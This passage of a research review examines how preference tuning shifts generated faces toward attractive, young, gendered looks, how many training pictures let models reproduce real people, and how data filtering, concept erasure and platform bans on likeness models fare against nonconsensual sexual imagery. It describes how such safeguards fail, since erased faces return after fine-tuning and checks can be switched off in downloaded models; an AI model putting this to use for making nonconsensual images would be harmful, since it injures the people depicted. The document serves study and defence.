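The same researchers also tuned the weights of two generators, Stable Diffusion 1.5 with HPSv2.1 and a smaller face generator with PickScore. In both, predicted attractiveness rose with training, and the faces became younger and more feminine. The rise in attractiveness matches the result of the tests on noise, though both generators are old.

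Faces can become more attractive without all converging on one average face. *Sculpting NeRF Geometry* (2026) describes tuning a generator of three-dimensional faces on human preferences. Most of the change in the faces' shape was not toward the average face. Faces compared before and after tuning showed a small but statistically detectable loss of identity. The faces were not those of particular people, but this is a rare measurement of whether preference tuning preserves a face's identity.

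### The direction depends on the reward

Cai, Qiu and colleagues (2025), in *From Preferences to Prejudice*, traced gender and ethnicity from preference datasets through reward models to video generators. Each prompt described a person doing one of 42 activities, such as baking or reading, without stating the person's gender. Three vision-language models, which can answer questions about images, classified the person in each video. Their combined answers on gender closely matched those of human annotators.

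The evidence from the datasets is weak. When one picture in a pair showed a man and the other a woman, annotators for HPD v2 favoured men for 18 of the 26 activities with enough data. Pick-a-Pic users favoured women for 11 of 18 activities. If each activity were equally likely to favour men or women, a split at least as uneven as 11 to 7 would occur about half the time.

The results from tuning are much clearer. Cai and colleagues tuned the same video generator separately with several reward models. They also built two reward models from nearly three million man-woman pairs, labelling the man as the winner in every such pair for one model and the woman for the other. The training data for both also included some ordinary preference pairs. The table converts their scores into the approximate share of videos that showed men. A reward gap of 1 means pictures of one gender scored one standard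 deviation higher on average.

| Reward used for tuning | Reward gap | Videos showing men |
|---|---|---|
| None | | 90% |
| HPSv2.0 | 0.60 toward men | 96% |
| HPSv2.1 | 0.10 toward women | 61% |
| PickScore | 0.12 toward women | 69% |
| Built to favour men | 1.53 toward men | 98% |
| Built to favour women | 0.74 toward women | 65% |

The two purpose-built rewards provide the strongest causal evidence in this literature. They were built from the same pictures with opposite labels and moved the same generator in opposite directions, so the base model's training data can't explain the difference.

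However, the size of the reward gap did not reliably predict the size of the shift. HPSv2.1 favoured women only slightly but moved the generator further than the reward built to favour them. It may have done so by rewarding attractive or youthful features that the generator associates with women, but Cai and colleagues didn't test this.

Other rewards can also change the result. T2V-Turbo, an existing video model, had been tuned with HPSv2.1 and two rewards for matching video to text. The share of men in its videos rose from about 88% to 92%, whereas HPSv2.1 alone lowered the share. A company that combines several rewards would therefore have to measure the outcome instead of predicting it from any one of them.

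Cai and colleagues also report shifts in ethnicity, but these are harder to interpret because one printed score is −0.43, while the lowest score their formula allows with seven groups is about −0.14. Their figures are therefore not a good check on the drift toward White faces that Abdel Magid and colleagues found.

### Proposed fixes

Mannering and colleagues suggest changing how people are asked to judge pictures. Asking about fidelity instead of aesthetic preference reduced the influence of attractiveness on their judgments but didn't remove it. People who spent longer on the survey also seemed less affected, though that difference wasn't statistically significant.

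For reward models that already exist, they propose a correction:

adjusted score = original score + b₀ × predicted attractiveness + b₁

They chose the two constants so that the adjusted score would contain as little information about attractiveness as possible while staying close to the original. They set the constants using 1,000 pictures from each generator and tested them on another 9,000. For Stable Diffusion 3.5 pictures scored by HPSv3, the correlation between score and attractiveness fell from 0.33 to 0.09. Results were similar for other combinations of generator and scoring model.

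The correction needs few resources, but it relies on a model that predicts attractiveness based on the tastes of the people who labelled its training data. Mannering and colleagues also didn't tune a generator with the adjusted scores, so it isn't known whether the faces would stay ordinary under optimization. Developers could try the same correction for skin exposure instead of attractiveness.

Cai and colleagues deliberately used a reward biased in the opposite direction from the generator. Their reward favouring women cut the share of men from 90% to 65%. They argue that a neutral reward would have left the imbalance in place. They also warn that people could use the same method to exclude a group on purpose.

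### The missing test of named people

Rewarding likeness directly, as ID-Aligner does, can improve it. *Identity-Preserving Image-to-Video Generation via Reward-Guided Optimization* (2025) describes tuning the video generator Wan 2.2 to preserve the face in a starting picture. The reward was again a face-recognition model's similarity score, on which 1 is a perfect match and unrelated faces score near 0. Average similarity rose from 0.58 to 0.69, and a second face-recognition model, not used for the reward, gave almost the same result. *UMO* (2025) uses this kind of reward for pictures that combine several people.

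These systems copy a face from a reference picture, so they don't show what happens when a user types a name and the reward comes from people's general preferences.

Preference optimization could make likenesses of real people better or worse. *Resolving the Identity Crisis in Text-to-Image Generation* (2025), which presents a way to stop generators from giving several people the same face, suggests that optimizing preference scores reinforces a model's general ability to follow prompts. Likenesses might improve because a name is part of the prompt. But the tendency toward attractive, young and White faces could make them worse.

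A first test would need no tuning. Researchers could collect pictures of the same public figure that range from a poor likeness to a good one, then score them with PickScore or HPSv3, once with the person's name in the prompt and once with "a person" instead. If better likenesses score higher only when the name is present, the reward model can recognise the person and rewards the resemblance. If the name makes no difference, tuning on that reward is unlikely to improve the likeness much.

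The full experiment would tune two copies of the same generator. Suppose 60 public figures agree to take part. Half the prompts for the first copy would name 30 of them, for example by asking for a named actor in a red coat. The second copy would get the same prompts with each name replaced by a description, such as "a middle-aged man". Both copies would have the same reward model, number of prompts and amount of training, and neither would train on the names of the other 30 people. The researchers would repeat the procedure several times, because two runs of the same training can differ by chance.

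Both copies and the original generator would then draw all 60 people in new scenes. A face-recognition model that had played no part in training would compare each result with real photographs of the person. It should also compare the result with photographs of other participants of similar age and sex, since a prettier, more generic face might become slightly more similar to everybody. The measure of likeness would be

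similarity to the named person − average similarity to the others

If the copy tuned on prompts with names drew the 30 people named in them better than the other copy did, but drew the other 30 no better, naming people would have improved only those particular likenesses. If it drew all 60 better, that would suggest a more general skill. If both copies did worse than the original model, the tendency toward idealized faces would probably have outweighed any benefit.

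The number of people matters more than the number of pictures, because a thousand pictures of one actor reveal little about other actors. With 30 people, the study would have about an 80% chance of detecting an average change of half a standard deviation. A null result should come with a confidence interval, so readers can see which effects remain possible.

Testing for sexualization needs a separate version of the experiment, because using real people could produce harmful pictures of them. Researchers could instead use invented adults whose names and faces the generator had learned before tuning. The prompts would describe ordinary scenes, and the researchers would measure skin exposure and NSFW rates for named and unnamed people in both copies. Human raters who didn't know which copy made each picture could check a sample, with separate error rates for women and men. The portraits of the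 real participants would show only head and shoulders, and a filter would delete anything sexual.

Researchers could also vary the share of tuning prompts that contain names from 5% to 50%, while keeping the total number of prompts fixed. If likeness or sexualization increased with that share, it would be the first direct evidence that greater demand for particular people changes what a preference-tuned generator produces.

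## Can filtering the data keep real people out?

Filtering can stop a base model from learning someone's face, because a model needs hundreds of captioned pictures of a person before it can draw them from their name. Most private people never appear that often. But this doesn't protect them from anyone who has photographs of them and a tool for training adapters or editing pictures. Keeping public figures out is much harder, because the web has so many pictures of them.

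### How many pictures a model needs

In *How Many Van Goghs Does It Take to Van Gogh?*, Verma, Rassin and colleagues (2024) estimated what they call the imitation threshold, the number of training pictures at which a model starts to reproduce a person's face. Finding it directly would mean training many copies of a model, each with a different number of pictures of the same person. They estimated this would cost about $10 million, so they compared different people within existing models instead.

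The researchers chose 400 celebrities and 400 politicians, some obscure and some very famous, and three versions of Stable Diffusion with searchable training data. For each person, they found the training pictures with the name in the caption and used face recognition to discard those that showed someone else. Each model then generated 1,000 images of each person, and software measured how closely the faces matched the training pictures. The researchers ranked the people from fewest training pictures to most and looked for the point where the match suddenly improved.

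| Model | Threshold for celebrities | Threshold for politicians |
|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.1 and 1.5 | 364 pictures | 234 pictures |
| Stable Diffusion 2.1 | 527 pictures | 369 pictures |

The first two models learned from 2.3 billion captioned pictures, so 364 pictures is about one in six million. Politicians may need fewer pictures because they more often appear alone. One person in the celebrity set had 706 training pictures but was alone in only six of them, and the model drew her poorly.

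Verma and colleagues conclude that the models can't imitate anyone with fewer than 200 pictures. That is a little too strong, because the threshold marks where likenesses improve across a group and doesn't guarantee anything about one person. The actress Thandiwe Newton at first looked like an exception, with a good likeness from only 172 pictures, but captions also spell her name "Thandie", and that spelling added 12,177 more. Aliases also explained most of the other exceptions of this kind. This supports the threshold, but a developer who tried to remove Newton by searching only for "Thandiwe" could have missed almost all of her pictures.

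### Fame and invented faces

Alper, Varadarajan and colleagues (2026), in *NAMESAKES*, studied newer generators whose training data are not fully public. They took 1,269 people with English Wikipedia pages and measured their fame by page views. Two versions of SDXL and two of Flux generated four pictures of each person, and face-recognition software compared these with the person's Wikipedia photograph. All four models produced closer likenesses of more famous people, with correlations between 0.36 and 0.53, so fame accounts for about 13% to 28% of the variation in likeness. Page views only roughly indicate how many pictures of someone a model trained on, so the correlation between likeness and the number of training pictures may be stronger.

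An image generator makes up a plausible face for a name it hasn't learned. Alper and colleagues invented a near-copy of each real name, such as "Jolie Fuster" for Jodie Foster. Familiar names tend to produce the same face every time, while unfamiliar ones produce a different face in each picture. Software using clues like this could often tell famous names from invented ones, but it did no better than chance on the least famous tenth of the real names. These people still have Wikipedia pages, so the models are probably even less likely to have learned an ordinary private person's face.

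This protection works only when the user has only the person's name. An adapter can add the missing face, and editing tools can copy it from a photograph.

A base model that can reproduce fewer people's faces may even push users towards adapters. Alper and colleagues found that the Flux models reproduced faces less faithfully than SDXL. Likeness adapters also made up a much larger share of Flux adapters on Civitai than of Stable Diffusion adapters. This is consistent with users making adapters for faces the model can't reproduce, but Flux also generated better photographs, which could explain the difference by itself.

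### Removing known links: LAION-5B

Developers' control over what a model learns is greatest before its main training begins. The best-documented clean-up of training data involved LAION-5B, a list of 5.8 billion links to pictures on the web, with their captions. Several versions of Stable Diffusion were trained on pictures from this list.

In December 2023, Stanford Internet Observatory's *Investigation Finds AI Image Generation Models Trained on Child Abuse* reported that the dataset included known child sexual abuse material. Researcher David Thiel had found 1,008 links to confirmed or likely abuse material. LAION, the nonprofit behind the dataset, withdrew it and released a cleaned version, Re-LAION-5B, eight months later (LAION, 2024).

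LAION did this without opening the pictures. Child protection organisations in Britain and Canada keep lists of hashes, short codes computed from a file or link. Identical files have the same hash, so a match identifies a known picture. LAION had already computed hashes for its own data to guard against tampering. It compared these with about 16 million from the two organisations and with further hashes from Thiel, then removed all 2,236 links that matched.

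LAION calls this number an upper bound because many of the links were probably dead, but the bound covers only material its partners already knew about. A hash list can't find a picture nobody has reported, and the kind of hash LAION used for images fails if someone resizes or otherwise alters the file.

LAION therefore also used a classifier that scores how likely a picture is to be unsafe. One release leaves out pictures with very high scores if their captions also contain suspicious keywords, about 65 million entries or 1.1% of the dataset. A stricter release leaves out 176 million entries, or 3%, including most NSFW material.

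Neither method looks for particular people. The closest LAION came to that was removing 399 links reported by Human Rights Watch. The linked pictures were not illegal but might reveal private information about children. LAION removed all the links, though it could confirm the problem for only some of them. This works for handling complaints, but someone first has to find the pictures among billions, and most people have no organisation to do that for them.

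Cleaning the list also doesn't change models already trained on the old one. Thiel praised the new version but called for those models to be withdrawn, according to ABC News' *Child abuse images removed from AI image-generator training source, researchers say*. Runway ML removed one of them, an older and lightly filtered version of Stable Diffusion, that same week.

### Removing sexual pictures

To draw a sexual picture of a real person, a model has to combine a face with a nude body. Developers who want to keep public figures in the training data can therefore filter out nudity instead.

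Stable Diffusion allows a rough before-and-after comparison. Its developer, Stability AI, trained version 1 on loosely filtered web data, removed adult content for version 2, and appears to have included it again for SDXL. *Video Deepfake Abuse* (Kamachee, Casper and colleagues, 2025) counted the models on Civitai that users had built from each. For every 100 models without an NSFW tag, there were about 49 with one for version 1, 20 for version 2 and 69 for SDXL. These ratios are more informative than the totals because version 2 was unpopular in general. But version 2 also had a new text encoder, the component that turns a prompt into numbers, and users complained that this version was bad at celebrities and artists as well as nudity. The filter probably contributed to the drop, but this comparison can't show how much.

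In a controlled experiment reported in *No Safe Dose*, Friedrich, Helff and colleagues (2026) trained the same image generator several times on about 8 million pictures, changing the share that a classifier had labelled unsafe. The label covered nudity and sexual content, but also violence, weapons and other categories. Each trained model generated pictures for 10,000 prompts, 9,000 of which were designed to elicit unsafe content.

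The share of unsafe output rose from 16.6% with no unsafe training pictures to 26.4% when 9.6% of the training pictures were unsafe. Sexual content and nudity varied most consistently with the training data. For the 1,000 ordinary prompts, about 1% of the output was unsafe whatever the model had trained on.

The 16.6% that remained wasn't mainly due to pictures the classifier had missed. Friedrich and colleagues repeated the training using only pictures that four classifiers all considered safe, and 13.6% of the output was still unsafe. A model can apparently assemble an unsafe picture from harmless parts. A text encoder trained to avoid unsafe meanings helped more, lowering the figure to 9.6%.

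Their most relevant result for preference optimization came from later tuning the cleanest model on a small set of attractive pictures. The four classifiers had labelled all of these pictures safe, but the model's unsafe output rose from 16.6% to 25.3%. They suggest that such tuning makes a model more capable and realistic in general, including at things its developers don't want. They didn't test reinforcement learning or training on preference pairs, so it's unclear whether those would have the same effect.

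Friedrich and colleagues found no measurable loss of quality from filtering, but other filters can reduce quality. *MOSS-Image Technical Report* (2026) describes an extra quality filter that cut an early model's score for drawing legible text from 0.52 to 0.12, and the model's developers dropped the filter. The loss depends on what else a filter removes along with the unwanted pictures.

### Removing people

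A filter has to be extremely thorough to keep out a famous person. Verma and colleagues eventually found 12,349 pictures of Thandiwe Newton. A filter that caught 94% of them would leave about 740, roughly twice the threshold for celebrities. The same filter would leave only 60 of a minor celebrity's 1,000 pictures, which is probably too few for a good likeness. Filtering therefore works best for people who are only moderately famous.

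Developers could also keep the pictures but remove the names, for instance by having software rewrite every caption as a plain description. The model would still learn what the faces look like but would have no names to attach to them. Alper and colleagues mention speculation among users that Flux's weakness with celebrities comes from rewritten captions or deliberate removal of names, but nobody outside the company seems to have confirmed either. Rewriting every caption would also remove other useful names. *Qwen-Image Technical Report* explains that its developers kept some original captions because machine-written ones often lack real-world knowledge, such as the names of plants and cartoon characters.

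Child safety organisations recommend keeping pictures of children out of datasets that contain adult sexual content, so that a model can't combine the two. *Evaluating Concept Filtering Defenses against Child Sexual Abuse Material Generation* (Creţu, Kireev and colleagues, 2025) is the most thorough test so far of removing a whole category of people. It covers more than 20 ways of detecting children in captioned pictures. The method with the highest detection rate, the 94% used in the Newton example, also wrongly flagged 35% of the pictures without children.

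They then trained generators from scratch on filtered and unfiltered versions of two datasets. The filter removed about 27% of the pictures in each dataset. For legal and ethical reasons, they tested the models with a harmless stand-in, a child wearing glasses, and had people judge the results.

The filter gave some protection. Pictures from the filtered models were much less likely to show a child wearing glasses, and the children who did appear looked at least six years older. But it took at most 12 attempts to have a 95% chance of getting such a picture. Creţu and colleagues also found that later tuning can undo the protection, even if the original filter was perfect.

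The filter also changed pictures of adults and places. Women generated for the prompt "mother" looked older. In the models trained on the larger dataset, which contained only pictures with faces, "mother" and "woman" produced more paintings and fewer photographs, and "playground" produced a playground less often. Most playground pictures with a visible face probably show children, so the filter removed most of the playgrounds too.

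A standard measure of overall image quality mostly failed to detect these changes. Friedrich and colleagues also relied on overall measures, which is a reason for caution about their finding that filtering does no measurable harm. If developers removed politicians from the training data, an average quality score might not reveal that the model had also become worse at drawing parliaments or press conferences.

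### Screening prompts and pictures in preference data

Preference datasets are far smaller than the main training data, so developers can check them more carefully. The simplest check is a list of banned words, but Pick-a-Pic's list missed sexual pictures generated from innocent prompts. *Position* (2024) presents prompts that mention nothing forbidden but can still produce pictures that are NSFW or show celebrities. One is for a sketch of a beautiful woman in the style of a life drawing. A word list can't catch what the generator adds to a picture, because it only checks what the user typed, and the reward model learns from those additions too.

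Developers therefore need to check the prompt and both pictures in each pair. A nudity classifier can do part of this, although the one Wang and colleagues used on DiffusionDB missed most NSFW images. Face recognition could flag some public figures, but developers would need reference photographs of everyone they wanted to find.

A filter that deletes every pair with a nude picture also deletes pairs that would teach a reward model to avoid nudity, such as those in which a user rejected an unrequested nude picture in favour of a clothed one. For sexual pictures of real people, deletion is still the better choice, because keeping them would mean storing NCII. For invented people, developers could delete only the pairs in which users preferred the nude picture. None of the research discussed here compares generators tuned on screened and unscreened versions of the same preference data, so the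 size of either effect is unknown.

### Dropping or masking names

Developers can also drop every prompt that names a real person, although the base model would retain the faces it has already learned. In the earlier hypothetical dataset, 10% of the prompts were requests for real people, and name-recognition software flagged 20% of all prompts with 40% precision and 80% recall. Dropping the flagged prompts would cut the share of requests for real people from 10% to 2.5%. It would also unnecessarily remove other prompts that make up 12% of the dataset, including many requests for a painting in some illustrator's style.

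Masking keeps the pair but replaces the name with a description, which could backfire. In the example of the actor in a red coat, the user chose the picture in which the actor was recognisable. If a developer later changes the prompt to "a person in a red coat", the pair trains the reward model to score the film star's face higher for a prompt that names nobody. Thousands of such pairs could make it favour famous faces in general. Nobody seems to have tested this inference, but developers can avoid the risk by dropping the pair or collecting new choices for the masked prompt.

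### Pairs in which the safe picture wins

Preference training can also make an image generator less likely to fulfil unsafe requests, if the training data include pairs in which the safe picture is preferred. *AlignGuard* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2024) generated such pairs automatically. A language model wrote prompts for 723 harmful concepts, then rewrote each prompt to remove the harmful part while changing as little else as possible. The image generator made a picture from each version, and DPO training treated the safe picture as the preferred response to the unsafe prompt.

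This teaches the generator to ignore part of what the user typed, which could make it worse at following prompts in general. Liu and colleagues therefore added a second training term, in which the same safe picture is also the preferred one for the safe prompt. They found that training on many concepts at once still reduced performance, so they trained a separate LoRA adapter for each category of harm and merged them into one. They report that the merged adapter outperformed earlier methods on many safety benchmarks without worsening pictures for safe prompts.

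To apply this to real people, developers would have to decide what the safe picture should show. If it shows the same actress clothed, the generator learns not to sexualize her, while if it shows a stranger, the generator learns not to draw her at all, which would also block harmless requests. The method also has to generate the losing picture, which for a real person would itself be NCII. Developers could use invented people instead and hope the training carries over to real ones, but *AlignGuard* doesn't test this.

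### Erasing a person from a finished model

Concept erasure changes the weights of a trained model so that it no longer draws a particular thing, such as one person's face. It avoids the expense of retraining from scratch and could let a developer respond to a complaint after release.

The usual test of whether a person has been erased from a model is whether software can still recognise them in its pictures. *TEA* (2026), which tests the erasure of up to ten celebrities at once, points out that a picture with no face also counts as "not recognised", so a method can score well by ruining the picture. Two existing methods, UCE and GLoCE, passed a check for this, with faces in more than 98% of their pictures.

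Erasing one person can also distort others, because a model uses many of the same components to draw every face. In *Erasing Without Collateral Damage* (2026), erasing Bruce Lee with an earlier method shifted pictures of Tom Cruise by 13.1 on a scale where 0 means no change. The paper's own method reduced this shift to 5.9 and removed Lee more thoroughly. The damage can extend beyond people, and *When Are Concepts Erased From Diffusion Models?* (2025) shows that erasing Van Gogh's style with some methods also changed pictures of churches. *Side Effects of Erasing Concepts from Diffusion Models* (2025) reports that attributes meant for an erased subject often appeared on other subjects in the picture.

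Erasure also may not last. Suriyakumar, Alur and colleagues (2024), in *Unstable Unlearning*, erased 100 celebrities from Stable Diffusion 1.4 with seven methods, then fine-tuned the model on pictures of other celebrities. They weren't trying to bring the erased faces back, but with most of the methods the faces returned.

| Erasure method | Erased celebrities recognised before tuning | After tuning |
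|---|---|---|
| UCE | 0.1% | 0.4% |
| MACE | 4% | 39% |
| EraseDiff | 0% | 69% |
| SHS | 8% | 89% |
| SalUn | 36% | 94% |
| ESD | 14% | 95% |
| SDD | 56% | 97% |

UCE held up well, so the problem isn't inevitable in practice. But Suriyakumar and colleagues tuned on ordinary pictures, and someone who wanted a face back could train on that face directly. Tuning a model on user preferences after erasing a person could also weaken the erasure, so developers should test it again afterwards.

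Erasure also has to be done one name at a time. Liu and colleagues note that existing methods damage a model when they erase more than about 100 concepts, and a base model can depict far more public figures than that. The base model has not learned the faces of most private people, so erasure does not apply to them.

A service can also leave the model's weights unchanged and add a learned prefix to every prompt, as *Anonymization Prompt Learning for Facial Privacy-Preserving Text-to-Image Generation* (2024) describes. The prefix made public figures much less recognisable in images from three generators, without needing a list of names. But people who run a downloaded model can leave the prefix out.

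### Checking the finished picture

A service can make a final check after an image is generated but before the user sees it. It can run one classifier that detects nudity and another that compares faces with photographs of people it wants to protect. Unlike a list of blocked words, the face comparison can catch a person's likeness even when the prompt doesn't mention them.

The face check may protect some people better than others. In tests by Alper and colleagues, human judgements of likeness correlated with the software's score at 0.74 for White faces, but only 0.44 for Black faces and 0.36 for Asian faces. These results come from 100 people, so the figures for each group are imprecise. A service would also have to store face data for everyone it protects, and private individuals may not want to hand over their photographs.

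People who download a model can switch such checks off. Kamachee and colleagues note that this was true of the safety classifier that came with the first Stable Diffusion. They argue that developers of downloadable models should rely more on filtered training data and on changes to the weights, which take more effort to reverse.

### News, satire and history

Removing public figures from the main training data would suppress a lot of legitimate speech, because the generator couldn't illustrate satirical columns or history lessons about presidents. It also might not prevent much abuse, since people determined to make sexual pictures of an actress could still use an adapter.

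Developers could keep public figures in the main training data but remove them from the preference data. A base model needs images of a politician to learn to draw that person's face, but a reward model doesn't need votes on those images to learn that hands should have five fingers or that a coat should be red when the prompt asks for a red one. The tuned model could still draw the president, but tuning wouldn't reward it for meeting the demand for particular people.

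This compromise leaves in place whatever likenesses the base model can already draw, including in sexual pictures if it has also learned nudity. Tuning could also make the likenesses worse, as it did in one of Xu and colleagues' setups, and developers who had dropped all the prompts with names might not notice. They could test for this with a separate set of non-sexual prompts about public figures, kept out of training. A narrower filter would drop only sexual prompts about real people and keep the political cartoons, but it would have to judge what each prompt is for, and it would miss sexual pictures that came from innocent prompts.

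### What developers disclose

Outsiders can rarely tell which of these steps a company has taken. Kamachee and colleagues read the reports on ten popular open video generators and wrote to all ten developers. They found information about filtering NSFW training data for only two. Wan's report mentioned it in a single sentence, and CogVideoX's developer described it in a brief email, the only reply they received. No developer reported testing whether users could restore unwanted abilities by tuning the model. Wan became one of the most popular models for NSFW video despite its stated filter, and without more detail nobody can tell why the filter didn't prevent this.

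Reports on image generators aren't much more informative about people. *Haste Makes Waste?* (2026), a study of safety in fast image generators, notes that developers usually don't disclose details of their training data. *HiDream-O1-Image* (2026) does describe its filters, which include an NSFW classifier and a check that all the reference pictures in a set show the same person. That check helps the model preserve a face, but it doesn't establish whether the person agreed to be included.

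## How have model-sharing sites responded?

Civitai banned models of real people in May 2025 and deleted at least 50,000 of them. By July, users had re-uploaded more than 5,000 to Hugging Face, mostly under names that hid whom they depicted. The ban made these models much harder to find, but nobody has measured whether people make fewer sexual pictures of real people as a result.

### Civitai's rules before the ban

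Civitai at first accepted models of real people but tried to control what pictures users made with them. After an investigation by 404 Media, it set the image generator on its site to block prompts that combined a celebrity's name with sexual terms. The block did not affect people who downloaded a model and ran it on their own computers.

Ghosh and colleagues report that between August 17 and 22, 2024, Civitai barred users from offering bounties, or payments, for models of real people. The site still allowed the models themselves, so users could download an actress's likeness for free.

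Civitai tightened its rules on April 23, 2025, banning depictions of incest, self-harm and several fetishes, as described in 404 Media's *Payment Processors Force AI Site Civitai to Remove Incest and Diapers*. It also demonetized content that showed real people and made that content harder to find.

Civitai lost its card payments despite these changes. On May 19 it announced that from that Friday users would no longer be able to buy its currency or start new memberships, according to 404 Media's *Civitai, Site Used to Generate AI Porn, Cut Off*. Civitai's *Policy Update* (2025), published the same week, announced a full ban on models and images based on real people, whether celebrities or private individuals, however innocent the picture. The ban included fan art of film characters if it showed the actor, such as Harrison Ford as Indiana Jones.

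### What the payment companies asked for

Almost everything known about the payment companies' demands comes from Civitai, which did not name the companies or publish their terms. In *From Regex to Real-Time* (2025), a history of its moderation, Civitai writes that in April 2025 it had to add several new content categories to meet payment processors' needs. A month later, it banned depictions of real people. Civitai called the ban "a requirement to continue conversations with specialist payment partners" and had to complete it that week. The ban therefore seems to have been a condition for talks with new payment companies rather than a demand from the old processor.

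Civitai also cited two new laws, the European Union's AI Act and the Take It Down Act, which President Trump had signed that week. The Take It Down Act concerns intimate images, so it can't explain why Civitai also removed portraits of fully clothed people. The payment companies' requirement better explains the breadth of the ban and the rush, although those companies may have been worried about the same laws.

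Civitai resumed card payments in October 2025, when it launched a service called Civitai Green with the payment company Stripe. It credits the return of card payments to its new moderation system, which includes software for detecting celebrities and other real people.

Tensor.Art, another model-sharing site, also restricted pornographic and celebrity models because of payment processors. It called the restrictions temporary, according to 404 Media's *Payment Processors Are Pushing AI Porn Off Its Biggest Platforms*.

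### What Civitai removed and what came back

The figure of at least 50,000 deleted models comes from Wagner and Cetinic's data, as reported in 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People*. It is plausible, although it is well above the number of models tagged "Celebrity" on the site at the end of 2024. At December's upload rate, that number would have reached about 46,000 by late May, and some likeness models never had the tag.

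Civitai let uploaders keep access to their models for a short time before it deleted them. Volunteers on Discord had started copying models earlier in May, and the announcement sped them up. Many of the copies went to Hugging Face under titles such as "Test model", so searching there for an actress's name would not find them. A separate archive site listed the original names and linked to the copies. 404 Media found the copies by looking up Wagner and Cetinic's list of deleted models on that site.

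About a tenth of the deleted models had reappeared within two months. The share is probably higher now, because hundreds of members of the Discord group were still re-uploading models when 404 Media published its report.

*Monet*, a later study by Wang and colleagues, found that 997 models Civitai had removed were still available through one archive site. They made up 12% of the 8,318 models in the study that were on the archive. That percentage doesn't show the share of Civitai's removed models that are still available. Few of the prohibited or restricted models the study counted advertised a real person's likeness.

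Wang and colleagues also describe a "migration" from Civitai to the archive on April 24, 2025, the day after Civitai tightened its rules. "Copying" would be more accurate, because the archive lists models from other sites and most of those in the study had not been removed from their original site. The number of new models of this kind on Civitai barely changed, from 451 in April to 446 in May, which isn't surprising, since most were for sexual content that Civitai still allowed.

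For a better test, researchers could pick several hundred deleted likeness models at random from Wagner and Cetinic's list, then check each month whether copies exist and how often people download them.

It is also unclear how well Civitai has enforced the ban on new uploads. Wang and colleagues don't report how many of the likeness models they found were on Civitai. In May 2026 Kamachee and colleagues searched Civitai and Hugging Face for terms often associated with nonconsensual imagery and got more than 29,000 results. The terms included common words such as "realistic" and "girl", so the total can't show how many models depict real people.

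Civitai's history of its moderation gives no figures for likeness models caught or missed. The company has been more open about child safety. In April 2024, it agreed to report its progress on this every three months, according to Portnoff in *Safety by Design Three-Month Progress Report*.

### Hugging Face's rules and enforcement

Hugging Face serves researchers and companies as well as hobbyists, and its rules on likenesses are open to interpretation. Hawkins and colleagues read them as requiring the consent of anyone depicted. 404 Media found that the rules required explicit consent for sexual content but did not explicitly forbid models of real people. Earlier, a co-founder of the company had removed a singing model of China's president, Xi Jinping, and said that impersonation without consent broke the site's terms. Yet 404 Media found that the site continued to host similar models of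 Joe Biden.

Hugging Face did not respond to 404 Media's questions about the 5,000 re-uploaded models. They were still online more than a week after the report, according to Transformer's *Why is Hugging Face hosting tools to make deepfake porn*. Kamachee and colleagues write that some stayed up for nearly five months despite repeated requests, and that others remained after the site began removing them.

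A year later, Bouchaud and Semenzin (2026), in *Unmoderated by Design*, examined another part of Hugging Face, its Spaces, which are free web apps that let people run a model in their browser. They collected up to 100 of the most-liked Spaces for each of 14 kinds of task and had a language model read the code of those that produced images or video. Of these, only 3% checked the output for harmful content, and none checked the prompt or the uploaded picture.

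They then asked nine models behind popular image-editing Spaces to undress a person in an AI-generated picture, and seven did. The summary of Moon's *Hugging Face reportedly plagued with AI models generating adult deepfakes* (2026) extends this finding to most of Hugging Face's more than 2.9 million models.

To see what people asked for, Bouchaud and Semenzin set up image-editing Spaces that logged each request and returned an error message instead of a picture. In one week they collected 1,081 distinct requests, 73% of them sexual. In 83% of the sexual requests, or about 61% of all requests, the user wanted to undress or otherwise sexualize the person in the uploaded picture. Nearly all of those targeted this way were women. About one in 15 sexual requests targeted a minor. Only 3.6% of all requests involved someone recognizable, such as a celebrity.

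Bouchaud and Semenzin consider 73% a lower bound for such Spaces because they did not advertise theirs for sexual use. The figure could still overstate how many users want sexual pictures, because someone who got an error message might have reworded the request and tried again, and each version would have counted separately. The researchers logged no account data, so they couldn't tell whether the requests came from a few persistent people or from many. They also don't know how many of the uploaded pictures showed real people.

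Even so, the experiment reveals a gap in Civitai's approach. None of these users needed a likeness model, because they had a picture to upload. Banning adapters for particular people mainly protects people famous enough for somebody to share an adapter of them, and does much less for a classmate or coworker.

### The tools a host has

**Hiding models from search** takes little effort and can keep casual users from finding them, but it also hides them from the people they depict. An actress who searches Hugging Face for her own name won't find a copied model of her named "Test model", so she can't ask the site to remove it. Uploaders can also get around word filters by altering names. Wang and colleagues found 66 models whose names disguised sensitive words with symbols or numbers.

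**Hash matching** is better suited to re-uploads. Civitai publishes a hash for each model file, and Wagner and Cetinic's list includes the hashes of deleted files, so Hugging Face could compare these hashes with those of its own files. Wang and colleagues recommend that sites share such hashes. As with LAION's pictures, a small change to the file defeats the check, and a new adapter trained on the same photographs has a different hash. But volunteers preserving exact copies have little reason to alter the files until a site starts checking, so matching could still remove many at first.

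**Proof of consent** is the only one of these tools that could distinguish an actor who wants to license their face from one who has never heard of the model. 3DExport, a marketplace for 3D models, requires prior written consent from the person, or authorization from the estate if the person is dead, under its *Real Person Likeness, Deepfake, and AI-Generated Content Policy*. A site would also have to check that the consent is genuine. As Ghosh and colleagues point out, when a Civitai user claimed that the pictures in a bounty showed his wife, the woman pictured had no way to confirm or deny it. Civitai said in May 2025 that it was working on standards for verifying consent, but its moderation history six months later doesn't mention them.

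Removal on request may work for a celebrity with a lawyer, but it is a poor main defence for anyone else because the person depicted must first find every copy.

**Banning repeat uploaders** looks promising because a small group does much of the archiving. Wang and colleagues traced 3,820 archived model files on Hugging Face to 424 accounts. About a third of the collections holding these files contained more than 100 model files each. Closing those accounts would remove a lot of material quickly, though their owners could open new ones. Some material is also duplicated. Two collections contain the same 9,982 files, so deleting only one collection would leave all of those files available.

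Sites could also check pictures made with their own tools, which could cover the editing apps that a ban on likeness models misses. Hugging Face could require such a check for Spaces that produce images, instead of leaving it to each Space's author. The check wouldn't include pictures made with downloaded models.

Cutting off payments has little direct effect on people who make likeness models, because most earned almost nothing from them on Civitai. It puts much more pressure on the host, which needs payments to stay in business. Under this pressure, Civitai tightened its rules on real people twice in about a month.

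### Do bans reduce abuse or move it?

Supporters argue that a ban removes the easiest way to get a likeness model. When Civitai announced its ban, 404 Media expected it to significantly hamper the making of nonconsensual pornography, "at least temporarily". In a note added to *Dramatic rise in publicly downloadable deepfake image generators* (2025), Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt welcomed the ban. Kamachee and colleagues argue more generally that obstacles reduce harm even if determined people can get around them.

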